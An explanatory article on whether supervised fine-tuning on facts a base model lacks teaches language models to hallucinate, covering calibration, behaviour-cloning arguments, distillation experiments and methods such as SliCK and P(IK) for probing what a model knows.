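# Fine-tuning on unfamiliar knowledge as a cause of hallucination

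## Facts, fine-tuning and hallucination in language models

Developers usually turn a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into an assistant in stages. They first train it on an enormous body of general text, then fine-tune it on example answers written by people or other models. Some of these answers state facts that the model never learned from the general text. Many researchers believe that learning to copy such answers teaches a model to assert things it does not know. This would make fine-tuning one cause of hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false.

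### Pre-training and stored knowledge

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating. The model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the probabilities. Pre-training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that come next in the training text get high probability, and the resulting model is called a base model.

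A base model continues text and is not trained specifically to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly supplies George W. Bush, then runs on to the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. The model had no document or search tool, so the name came from its parameters. Facts that a model can produce in this way make up its stored knowledge.

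The usual test of stored knowledge is closed-book question answering, in which the model receives a question and nothing else. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) gave the test its name in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, where they trained Google's T5 models to answer quiz questions this way. The version with 220 million parameters got 29.1% of one test set right, and the version with 11 billion got 50.1%. They also noted that the model produces realistic-looking answers when it is unsure. An open-book test adds a passage that contains the answer. In *NanoKnow* (2026), every model tried became much more accurate with such a passage, though larger models gained less.

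Automatic scoring can inflate the error rates in these tests. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that their scoring program had marked wrong because they did not match the answer key. Only 62% were actually wrong. The rest were correct but worded differently, correct but missing from the key, or answered questions with no fixed answer.

A model can answer a question wrongly even when its parameters contain the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original text leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions (which band played its first gig at this club, and where did that band play its first gig).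 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them without written reasoning before the answer. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in pre-training, so these figures probably overstate how well the models do on more obscure facts. Still, the results show that there is no sharp line between facts a model has and facts it lacks, and that where a fact falls depends partly on how knowledge is tested.

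Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them, and a single mention in the training text is often not enough for that. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the resulting errors. Roughly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models therefore hallucinate before any fine-tuning, and how much fine-tuning adds is an open question.

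### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model further on demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and an answer that the model must learn to reproduce. The person or model that wrote the answer is the demonstrator. In Lambert's example, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if it were writing a quiz. After SFT, it answers that the capital of France is Paris.

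The loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has the same form as in pre-training. For a prompt *x* and a demonstrated answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it is the sum

L = − [ log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁) ]

Each term in the loss depends on the probability the model assigned to one token of the answer, given the prompt and the part of the answer before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss normally excludes the prompt's tokens because the aim is to train the model to produce answers, not to predict what users write. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes training as making the expert's solution a likely completion of the prompt, token by token.

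*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the same loss in terms of a target distribution, which at each position gives probability 1 to the token the demonstrator used and 0 to every other token in the vocabulary. Even an equally good synonym gets 0, as does the beginning of "I don't know" unless the demonstrator wrote that.

One demonstration in a public collection of crowd-written conversations answers the prompt "what is dark matter" by describing a hypothetical form of matter that does not interact with the electromagnetic field and is thought to make up about 85% of the matter in the known universe. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested how much of this answer a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, could recall. They asked it five questions about the percentage and took two answers to each. All ten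 answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, not of its matter. For each of the other seven factual claims in the demonstration, at least eight of the model's ten answers agreed with the claim.

Becker and colleagues point out that such a demonstration carries two signals. It shows the model how to answer, in this case by starting with a definition, keeping it to two sentences and giving a figure. It also makes factual claims, one of which differs here from what the model has stored. The loss adds up the tokens of both kinds with no distinction between them, so training on this answer raises the probability of "85" in that place, even though the model would have written something else. A demonstration is unfamiliar if its answer needs a fact the base model lacks, and familiar if the model already has the facts. Long answers often mix the two, as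 this one does, so many studies look at the separate claims within an answer. The argument about guessing begins with whether the model learns the new figure or a general readiness to supply figures.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually follows SFT, the model writes its own answers, a reward scores each answer as a whole, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) compares the two objectives. The difference that matters for facts is that SFT makes whatever the demonstrator wrote more likely, while RL can only make more likely something the model itself produced.

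### Three meanings of hallucination

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. Everyone would call this hallucination, but researchers define the word in at least three ways and so disagree about other cases.

Hallucination most commonly means a false statement that sounds plausible and that the model presents as true. Kalai and colleagues use this definition, and it is what the word means when used without qualification. They also mention a common alternative, a statement with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Under that definition, a correct guess is also a hallucination. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use the word more narrowly, for a wrong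 answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, which might be called a lost answer.

| What the model states | False statement | Statement without a basis | Lost answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong birthday for someone whose birthday it never learned | yes | yes | no |
| A guessed birthday that happens to be right | no | yes | no |
| A popular misconception that it met in its training text | yes | no | no |
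| That Milan is in Greece, when before fine-tuning it put Milan in Italy | yes | yes | yes |

The two kinds of study accordingly measure different things. Becker and colleagues check the claims in a model's answers against Wikipedia or web search results and count the unsupported ones, regardless of what the base model knew. They state that support and knowledge are separate properties, because evidence may support a claim that the base model cannot recall, and the base model may firmly recall a claim that is false. Kaplan and colleagues select questions that the base model answers correctly every time, keep some of them out of the training data, and track accuracy on those during fine-tuning. This cleanly measures damage to stored knowledge, but it cannot detect an invented birthday, because the base model never had the right one. A method that protects old facts may therefore do very well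 on this measure and still leave the model as likely as before to make up what it never knew. Results from the two kinds of study are not interchangeable, even where both report "fewer hallucinations".

### Calibration and expressed confidence

A model's uncertainty can show in the probability it gives to an answer or in the words it writes around the answer, such as "certainly", "I think" or "90% sure", and the two may not match.

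A language model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 30% are right about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster for whom it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Pre-training tends to produce calibrated models. If a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would lower the loss, so training should already have made that correction. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that calibration extends to the meaning of answers, not only their exact wording. Nearly all the base models in its tests were well calibrated in this sense, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, as long as they answered without first reasoning in writing.

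Later training often makes a model's calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, while expected calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 13.1%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern and attributes it partly to RL from human feedback. Finished instruction-tuned models have often been through both SFT and RL, so this kind of comparison does not show how much of the harm comes from SFT alone.

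A well-calibrated model can still state falsehoods. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it must give a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its probabilities reflect the uncertainty, but the reader sees only the date unless the model has learned to express that uncertainty in words or to abstain, which means answering "I don't know" or otherwise declining to state a fact.

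The confidence a model expresses in words does not reliably match the probabilities it assigns. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), responses that gave the same answer to the same question reported different levels of confidence. One reason to expect a mismatch is that SFT trains a model to copy the expressions of doubt in a demonstration as it would any other tokens. The answer about dark matter, for example, includes "hypothetical", "thought to" and "if it does exist". These hedges reflect what physicists are unsure of, and they would be the same whether the base model gave the figure of 85% a high probability or almost none.

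### Scoring long answers

Closed-book questions with one short answer are easy to mark, but people also ask chatbots for explanations and biographies, and a single paragraph of that kind can be right in ten places and wrong in five. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced what became a standard way of dealing with this. They asked models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators broke each biography into claims, short statements with one piece of information each, and other annotators then looked up every relevant claim in the English Wikipedia. The score of one answer *y* is

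f(*y*) = (number of claims in *y* that the source supports) ÷ (number of claims in *y*)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(*y*) over all the prompts that it answered. ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, scored 58.3%, with about 35 claims to a biography. Its score fell from 80% to 16% between the best-known and the most obscure people, and for every model they tested the claims late in an answer were less accurate than the early ones. Because the manual work cost $4 an answer, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model does the splitting and the checking. It came within 2 percentage points of the human result, and later studies mostly use descendants of it.

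The score has limits that affect comparisons of training methods. It weighs all claims equally, whether they concern a person's profession or a minor award. An unsupported claim is also not necessarily false. When Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from a search-based system, some had failed only because Wikipedia did not mention them. The formula measures precision, the share of a model's claims that are supported, and ignores how much the model said, so a model can raise its score by saying less.

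Min and colleagues leave abstentions out of the average when they calculate FActScore. Becker and colleagues use the same name for a score that counts every refusal as a fully supported answer, which can raise the result considerably. Qwen 3 Instruct, a finished assistant from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 243 of their 500 biography prompts, and 60.5% of the claims in the biographies it did write had support. Its FActScore was 79.3% by their rule, but would have been about 60% with the refusals left out.

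## Why copying a better-informed demonstrator could teach a model to guess

SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, the practice of training a system to copy a demonstrator's actions by making those actions as probable as possible. For a language model, the actions are the tokens of an answer. Between 2021 and 2023 several researchers argued that behaviour cloning goes wrong when the demonstrator knows more than the system that copies them. For chatbots, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

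1. Demonstrators know things that the base model does not, and their answers draw on this knowledge.
2. Training makes these answers more probable whether or not the model has the knowledge behind them.
3. What the model learns from such answers is partly a general habit of stating facts, not only the particular facts.
4. Therefore, when a new question asks for a fact that the model lacks, it states something anyway.

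This soon became a standard explanation of hallucination. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) says that supervised fine-tuning sometimes trains models to fit answers beyond their knowledge, which leaves them more likely to fabricate than to refuse. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) calls the idea a common conjecture. The disagreement is largely about whether models learn a general habit of guessing, since the premise about demonstrators is hard to deny and the premise about training is mostly mathematical.

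### What demonstrators know

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from its base model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and assembled some 13,000 prompts for SFT. A contractor writing about a film or a town presumably uses memory or looks things up, and can't see whether GPT-3 has the same facts.

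A demonstrator can have advantages over the model other than knowing more facts. In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, Gao (2021) gives the example of a demonstrator who has more common sense than the model and so seldom has to ask the user for clarification. A model that copies this demonstrator will ask just as seldom, even though it needs clarification more often. A demonstrator and a model with the same information can also differ in what they can work out from it. If the demonstrator is good at mental arithmetic and uses a calculator only for hard sums, a model that is worse at arithmetic will learn to use the calculator too rarely.

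OpenAI's instructions may have widened this gap. Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors to infer what the user wanted as best they could, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The best reply to some of the skipped prompts was probably a clarifying question.

Developers could in principle close the knowledge gap by putting everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt. Gao considers this impractical because people leave so much unsaid, and also points out that if the developers forget something, the model will guess without giving any sign that information is missing.

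### What the loss rewards

Suppose a user asks when a certain singer was born. The demonstrator knows the year, but the base model has only some indirect evidence and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to 1948, 0.3 to 1951 and 0.2 to 1953. Suppose also that the model is well calibrated, so that over many similar questions the year it ranks first is right 50% of the time, the second 30% and the third 20%.

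Demonstrators write the true year, which is the model's top choice in 50% of these cases and the other two years in 30% and 20%. The average loss is lowest, at about 1.03, when the model's probabilities match these frequencies. If the model put 0.9 on its top choice and 0.05 on each of the others, the average loss would be about 1.55. If it started from the matching probabilities and moved half of the total to "I don't know", the probability of each year would halve, and the loss would rise by log 2 to about 1.72. In this example, then, training penalises the model for answering "I don't know" even though it can't tell which year is correct.

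The best imitator therefore states one year without hedging, as the demonstrators did. If it samples the year from its probabilities, it is right with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A program that always picked the most probable year would be right half the time, but it would also answer without hedging.

The model copies abstention in the same way. Suppose the demonstrators gave a year for 980 out of 1,000 such questions and wrote "I don't know" for the other 20. The best imitator also abstains about 20 times. Of the 980 years it states, about 372 are right and 608 are wrong. The prompts may contain hints about which questions stumped the demonstrators. If the demonstrators tended not to know about obscure singers, for example, the model can learn to abstain on questions about obscure singers. But this teaches the model what the demonstrators didn't know, which may differ from what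 the model itself doesn't know.

Gao expresses the general point in one identity:

P(*x*) = Σₕ P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*)

Here *x* is an answer and *h* is the information the demonstrator had but the model lacks. P(*h*) is the model's belief about that information, and P(*x* | *h*) is the probability that a demonstrator who had it would write *x*. The left side is the probability that a perfect imitator writes *x*. The right side describes drawing a value of *h* from one's own beliefs and then writing what someone who had seen that value would write. The two sides are equal for every answer, so copying someone who saw *h* is equivalent to guessing *h* and acting as if one had seen it.

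This matters more in long answers than in one-word answers. A biographer who knows that the singer was born in 1948 might add that she turned 20 in 1968, just as her first record came out. A model that has only guessed 1948 adds the same kind of detail just as confidently.

The title of Gao's post can be misleading, because the perfect imitator's token probabilities are still calibrated. They match its beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only its behaviour is miscalibrated, because it writes as if it were certain.

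### Treating a guess as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a paper from DeepMind, examines what happens after a model guesses. In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the expert opens each box half of the time, and that the opened box always contains the prize.

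Both observations are correct as predictions about the expert. But when the model chooses a box itself, it picks box 1 with probability 1/2. In the records, the prize was always there when box 1 was opened, so the model then assigns probability 1 to finding it there, although the true probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

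They trace the error to a confusion between two probabilities. Let θ stand for the box with the prize and *a* for the box that the model opens:

P(θ = 1 | *a* = 1) = 1, but P(θ = 1 | do(*a* = 1)) = 1/2

The first is the right one to use after watching an expert open box 1, because the expert's choice depended on where the prize was. The second uses the *do*-operator from the theory of causation, which marks an action that somebody chose without knowing its usual cause. Such an action gives no evidence about θ, so the belief doesn't change.

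The same can happen to the model that wrote 1948. Stated birth years were always correct in the demonstrations, so the model treats a year that appears earlier in the conversation as settled. If the user then asks how old the singer was in 1970, the model answers 22. If the user asks whether it is sure, a demonstrator in that position would have said yes, but the model's initial evidence still supports only a probability of 0.5 that 1948 is correct.

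Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer game. One of five slot machines paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert who knew the best machine chose it in 60% of rounds. A model then imitated the expert for 20 rounds without being told which machine was best. When the model treated its own earlier choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of them, it stuck almost entirely to a machine that paid out only 5 times in 20 rounds. When it treated its choices as interventions, it moved to the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are a weak test, but they illustrate how a model can come to treat its own guess as evidence that the guess was right.

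In chatbots, the size of this effect depends on the prompt. Ortega and colleagues expect it to be small if the text available to the model reveals most of what the demonstrator knew, and large if that text is ambiguous. Their remedy requires an expert who responds to situations the model has created, such as by showing what to write after the model has written a doubtful year. Ordinary SFT uses recorded demonstrations, in which the demonstrator always continues from their own words. Ortega and colleagues regard learning the right behaviour from such recordings as an open problem.

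### From single answers to a habit

The argument so far concerns an ideal imitator, and real training might work differently. The claim that unfamiliar demonstrations teach a general habit became influential mostly through a talk that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave at Berkeley on 19 April 2023. Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* introduces him as the lead developer of ChatGPT. The talk is still commonly cited, including by Kaplan and colleagues in 2026, although they favour a rival account in which new facts interfere with stored ones.

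According to a report by the news site The Decoder, Schulman compared a model's stored knowledge to a graph of connected facts. In this analogy, fine-tuning teaches the model a function that operates on the graph and outputs tokens. Suppose one demonstration gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction. If that fact is already in the graph, the model learns to look up what it knows and report it. Suppose another demonstration gives the name of the Han Solo spin-off film as *Solo*, and that fact is not in the graph. The model could not have looked up this answer, so it learns to answer without a lookup. Training on this demonstration therefore encourages the model to make things up, even though the answer is correct.

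Goldberg (2023) argued in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model trained on an answer it did not know may memorise the question and answer, or it may generalise from the example and learn to make up answers. Memorising does no harm but achieves little, since developers want good answers to questions that are not in the training data. Goldberg concluded that developers need RL for questions about stored knowledge. RL gives the model's own guesses low scores when they are wrong, although rewards that favour abstention are difficult to get right.

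Goldberg's claim that the argument provably holds seems too strong. The dilemma shows that generalising from an unfamiliar example would be harmful, but not that models do so to any great extent. Suppose a model could learn either to answer when it is sure and abstain otherwise, or to always give its best guess. Both policies produce the same answers on familiar demonstrations, so training on these does not favour either. On unfamiliar demonstrations, only the policy of always guessing gives the demonstrated answer any probability. A few such examples among thousands of familiar ones might therefore have a large effect on which policy the model learns, or the model might fit them individually without changing its general policy.

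The model can follow the cautious policy only if it can tell when it is sure. Schulman thought that models can do this at least for simple questions. Deleting every unfamiliar demonstration would remove the pressure to guess without teaching the model to abstain. If the remaining examples contain only confident answers, they do not show the model what to do when it has no answer.

InstructGPT gives some reason to expect broad generalisation. More than 96% of its training data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that it sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though it often answered in English. They give examples but no measurements. They also give an example that may show undesirable generalisation. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model described what "some experts believe" about the practice. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the cause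 was a lack of training prompts with false premises. If they are right, the model had learned from many sensible questions to respond with an explanation, and did so even when the question made no sense. However, this evidence is suggestive at best, because they picked the prompt to illustrate a weakness and InstructGPT had been through RL as well as SFT.

### Demonstrators who know less than the model

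Conversely, copying a less-informed demonstrator could teach a model to abstain on questions it could answer correctly. In the singer example, suppose the model gives the true year a probability of 0.95, while demonstrators know the birth years of only 70% of such singers and write "I don't know" for the rest. The best imitator abstains on 30% of the questions, even though it would have answered nearly all of those correctly.

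The Decoder reports the same converse from Schulman's talk, that training on wrong answers can lead a model to withhold information. If the right answer is in the graph and the demonstration gives a different one, the model learns not to report the answer it has stored. Gao considers this case less dangerous than the other, but still a problem. A model that withholds stored information may seem less capable than it is. It may also waste effort, for example by requesting information it does not need and then discarding it to reach the same poor decision as the demonstrator.

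The same set of demonstrations can teach a model both to guess and to abstain unnecessarily, because a demonstrator may know more than the model about local restaurants and less about organic chemistry. A larger base model stores more knowledge, so fewer of the same demonstrations will be unfamiliar to it and more of the abstentions will be unnecessary. Gao still expects the problem to persist even in superhuman models, because nothing in the training objective matches a model's confidence to its own knowledge.

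### Copying a stronger model

As a shortcut, developers often fine-tune a small model on answers written by a larger one, a practice called distillation. An early example was Alpaca, which Stanford researchers built from Meta's LLaMA. The larger model usually has more stored knowledge, so its answers should contain many facts that the smaller one lacks. Schulman therefore predicted that models trained this way would hallucinate more. Goldberg added that they might also abstain on questions they could have answered, in cases where the larger model lacked the answer.

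The first results showed that imitation does not transfer much knowledge. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that models trained on the outputs of systems such as ChatGPT copied their style and got better at following instructions, but fell short on factual accuracy. Human raters had trouble noticing the shortfall. This is consistent with Schulman's prediction but does not confirm it, because a model can fail to become more accurate without getting worse.

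Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested the prediction. They had two versions of LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, answer questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA. They kept each model's correct answers as demonstrations and replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know", which produced two training sets, each matched to what one model knew. They fine-tuned the smaller model on each set and tested it on about 17,500 new questions after each of five passes through the data.

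| Training data for the 7B model | Wrong answers | Correct answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to its own knowledge | 704 | 7,043 | 9,777 |
| Fitted to the 13B model's knowledge | 1,491 | 7,830 | 8,202 |

These are averages over the five tests. On every test, the smaller model gave more wrong answers with the larger model's data, by between 44% and 234%. Wee and Baghdadi take this as confirmation. But the smaller model also abstained about 1,575 fewer times, and the extra answers were split almost evenly between right and wrong. Whether that is a loss depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

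The experiment also leaves the cause uncertain. The larger model got more questions right, so its training set contained fewer examples of "I don't know", as Wee and Baghdadi note. The smaller model may have abstained less because it saw fewer abstentions, not because the answers were unfamiliar. An imitator that abstains as often as its demonstrator would do the same, so the result supports that part of the argument. Isolating the effect of unfamiliar facts would have required the same number of abstentions in both training sets.

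*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) suggests that the larger model's confidence matters as well as its knowledge. It reports that RL can make a large model overconfident, and that smaller models trained on its outputs become overconfident too, which leads them to hallucinate, mostly on questions about stored knowledge. In this case the larger model is asserting things without a good basis, so the smaller one would learn to do the same even if both had the same facts.

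*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that a smaller model hallucinates less when it trains on several answers sampled from a larger model for each question instead of one. A single answer doesn't show whether the larger model would have answered differently on another try. With several, the smaller model can learn where the larger one was uncertain. It still doesn't learn the limits of its own knowledge, and the method probably would not help with facts that the larger model gives correctly every time but the smaller one lacks.

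### Could fine-tuning simply store the fact?

Several readers objected in the comments under Goldberg's post. One argued that Schulman's picture works only if fine-tuning changes just the function that reads the graph of facts, and not the graph itself. In practice, developers usually adjust parameters throughout the network. On this view, fine-tuning is just more pre-training, and training on the question about Han Solo may add *Solo* to the graph, so the model will have the answer the next time somebody asks.

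The objection is right that fine-tuning can store facts, and the image of a fixed graph is too simple. But a model can both store a fact and learn to guess from the same demonstration. The model does not yet have the fact when it trains on the demonstration, and the same parameter update can make it more likely to answer *Solo* and more likely to name films in general. Remembering *Solo* afterwards also does not help the model with the next film it has never heard of.

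Fine-tuning also seems to store new facts slowly. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, describes fine-tuning as mostly unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, citing the fact that it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pre-training. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models trained on facts about new individuals learned them slowly, while their accuracy on the individuals from pre-training dropped quickly. So fine-tuning may do harm even when it does store new facts.

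### Does pre-training not do the same?

Every fact in the pre-training text is unfamiliar to the model at first, and pre-training uses the same kind of loss as fine-tuning. If copying unfamiliar facts taught models to guess, pre-training should already have taught them to on a vast scale. The reader who made the first objection assumed everyone agreed that pre-training has no such effect, and concluded that fine-tuning should have none either.

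The better reply is that pre-training does have this effect. Kalai and colleagues proved that it leads to errors even when the text contains none. *How do language models learn facts?* found that models began to make overconfident wrong predictions about people absent from their training data at the same time as they began to learn facts about the people in it. A model that knows nothing about a person should instead fall back on how common each possible answer is in general. Gao regards pre-training as behaviour cloning on a larger scale, with everyone who wrote the text as a demonstrator.

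This reply limits the argument, because it means that fine-tuning does not create the tendency to guess. Fine-tuning could still narrow the way the model speaks. Pre-training text comes from people who know the answer, but also from people who are unsure, ask questions or change the subject, and a base model may continue a question in any of these ways. SFT trains it to continue as a helpful and well-informed person would, so it guesses more often and sounds more certain when it does. The argument alone does not show how large this effect is, or how much of it depends on unfamiliar facts rather than the confident format.

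### Did InstructGPT not hallucinate less after SFT?

Another reader pointed to OpenAI's own results, in which GPT-3 hallucinated in 41.4% of cases, the version after SFT in 7.8%, and the finished InstructGPT, after RL, in 17.2%. SFT appears to reduce hallucination and RL to increase it again, which seems to be the opposite of what Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, said in the talk.

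However, these figures cover only tasks in which the prompt supplies a text and the answer should draw on nothing else, such as summarising an article. Ouyang and colleagues define hallucination as making up information that is not in the input. Goldberg separates such tasks from questions that call on stored knowledge, and applies the argument only to the latter. When the demonstrator and the model see the same article, the demonstrator has little extra information that the model would have to guess, and a contractor who keeps to the article teaches the model to do the same. The drop to 7.8% is therefore compatible with the argument but is not evidence for it.

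The InstructGPT paper also has results for questions without a supplied text. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer like "I have no comment" counts as true but not as informative. The largest models, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows when the prompt contained only a few sample questions and answers:

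| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| After SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| InstructGPT, after SFT and RL | 71.2% | 68.9% |

After SFT, the model gave far fewer false answers. Almost all of the improvement came from true but uninformative answers, which rose from about 3% to 24%. SFT had made the model more cautious, which counts against any claim that SFT always teaches models to guess. This result fits the narrower claim that models copy the demonstrator's level of caution, if the contractors often gave guarded answers. Ouyang and colleagues say that the contractors took truthfulness into account, but they don't say how often the contractors declined to answer.

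Misconceptions are also a special case because they may appear many times in a model's training text, whereas the argument concerns facts that the model never learned. A direct test needs to vary the share of unfamiliar facts in the demonstrations and keep everything else the same. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* took this approach.

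## How to tell whether a model knows a fact

To vary the share of unfamiliar demonstrations in an experiment, researchers must first determine which ones are unfamiliar. Nobody can yet read a list of facts out of a model's parameters, so researchers infer what a model knows from its behaviour, mostly by asking it questions many times. They disagree about how often, and in how many wordings, it must answer correctly to count as knowing a fact, and about whether it may reason first, so the same demonstration can count as familiar in one study and unfamiliar in another.

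### SliCK

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* introduced SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the Wikidata database into simple questions such as where a person was born. The model was PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. For each question, the procedure has four steps:

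1. Write ten prompts that all end with the question. A base model may not answer a bare question, so each prompt opens with four solved examples of the same kind. A prompt asking what work Ron Konopka does, for instance, first gives the occupations of four other people. Each prompt uses different examples, because the choice of examples can change the answer.
2. Take one greedy answer per prompt, which the model produces by choosing the most probable token at every step.
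3. Draw 16 more answers per prompt at random, at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature (T) controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, and greedy answers correspond to a temperature of 0.
4. Compare all the answers with the one in the dataset and compute two fractions:

P_Correct(T = 0) = correct greedy answers ÷ 10

P_Correct(T > 0) = correct sampled answers ÷ 160

These fractions determine the category:

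| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | some correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

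Suppose a question asks where Ada Lindqvist, an invented painter, was born, and the correct answer is Gothenburg. Seven of the ten greedy answers are Stockholm and three are Malmö, so the first fraction is 0. Six of the 160 sampled answers are Gothenburg, so the second fraction is 0.0375 and the question is WeaklyKnown. It would have been MaybeKnown if one greedy answer had been Gothenburg, and Unknown if none of the sampled answers had been correct either.

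Whether a fact is classed as WeaklyKnown or Unknown depends on how many answers are sampled. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being right, a set of 160 would include at least one right answer about 80% of the time. With only the 16 samples from a single prompt, that would happen 15% of the time.

No independent record exists of what a model knows, so the study checked its categories indirectly. If the base model lacks a fact, fine-tuning it on other questions should not enable it to answer. The fine-tuned models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, so few of these labels were wrong. This error rate was higher with fewer than ten prompts per question. The check doesn't rule out that some WeaklyKnown answers were lucky guesses.

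Automatic scoring is a smaller source of error. Of 100 answers the program rejected, ten were paraphrases of the expected answer or differed from it only in how specific they were.

SliCK also takes a lot of compute. It makes 170 model calls per question, and the study needed more than 15 million, which is partly why it covered only one model. Using invented facts would have taken much less compute, since no model can know them. However, a false birthplace for Barack Obama would contradict a fact the model already knows, which may not have the same effect as adding a new one. Facts about invented people avoid this problem but are unrepresentative, because a new fact usually concerns a person or place the model already has some information about.

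### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic developed two other measures in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. One of them, P(True), is the probability a model assigns to option A when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. They used it to judge the model's own answers. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right much more often than usual when P(True) was above 50%. Without solved examples in the prompt, though, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%.

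The SliCK study instead applied P(True) to the dataset's correct answer and treated a low score as a sign that the model lacked the fact. When SliCK and P(True) classified the same share of questions as Unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered far more of P(True)'s Unknown questions than SliCK's, so SliCK was better at finding facts the model lacked. The study describes this comparison as preliminary. Its P(True) prompt also had no solved examples, and Kadavath and colleagues had found P(True) less reliable without them.

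To estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know", Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". On new trivia questions, the predictions were well calibrated. About 86% of the time, a question that the model usually got right received a higher score than one it usually got wrong, where chance would give 50%. When the model trained on trivia was instead tested on supplying the last word of a passage, the figure was only 61%.

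A predictor like this might learn only which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different pre-training text. Each predictor was somewhat better at predicting its own model's success than the other's, so it had learned at least something about that model.

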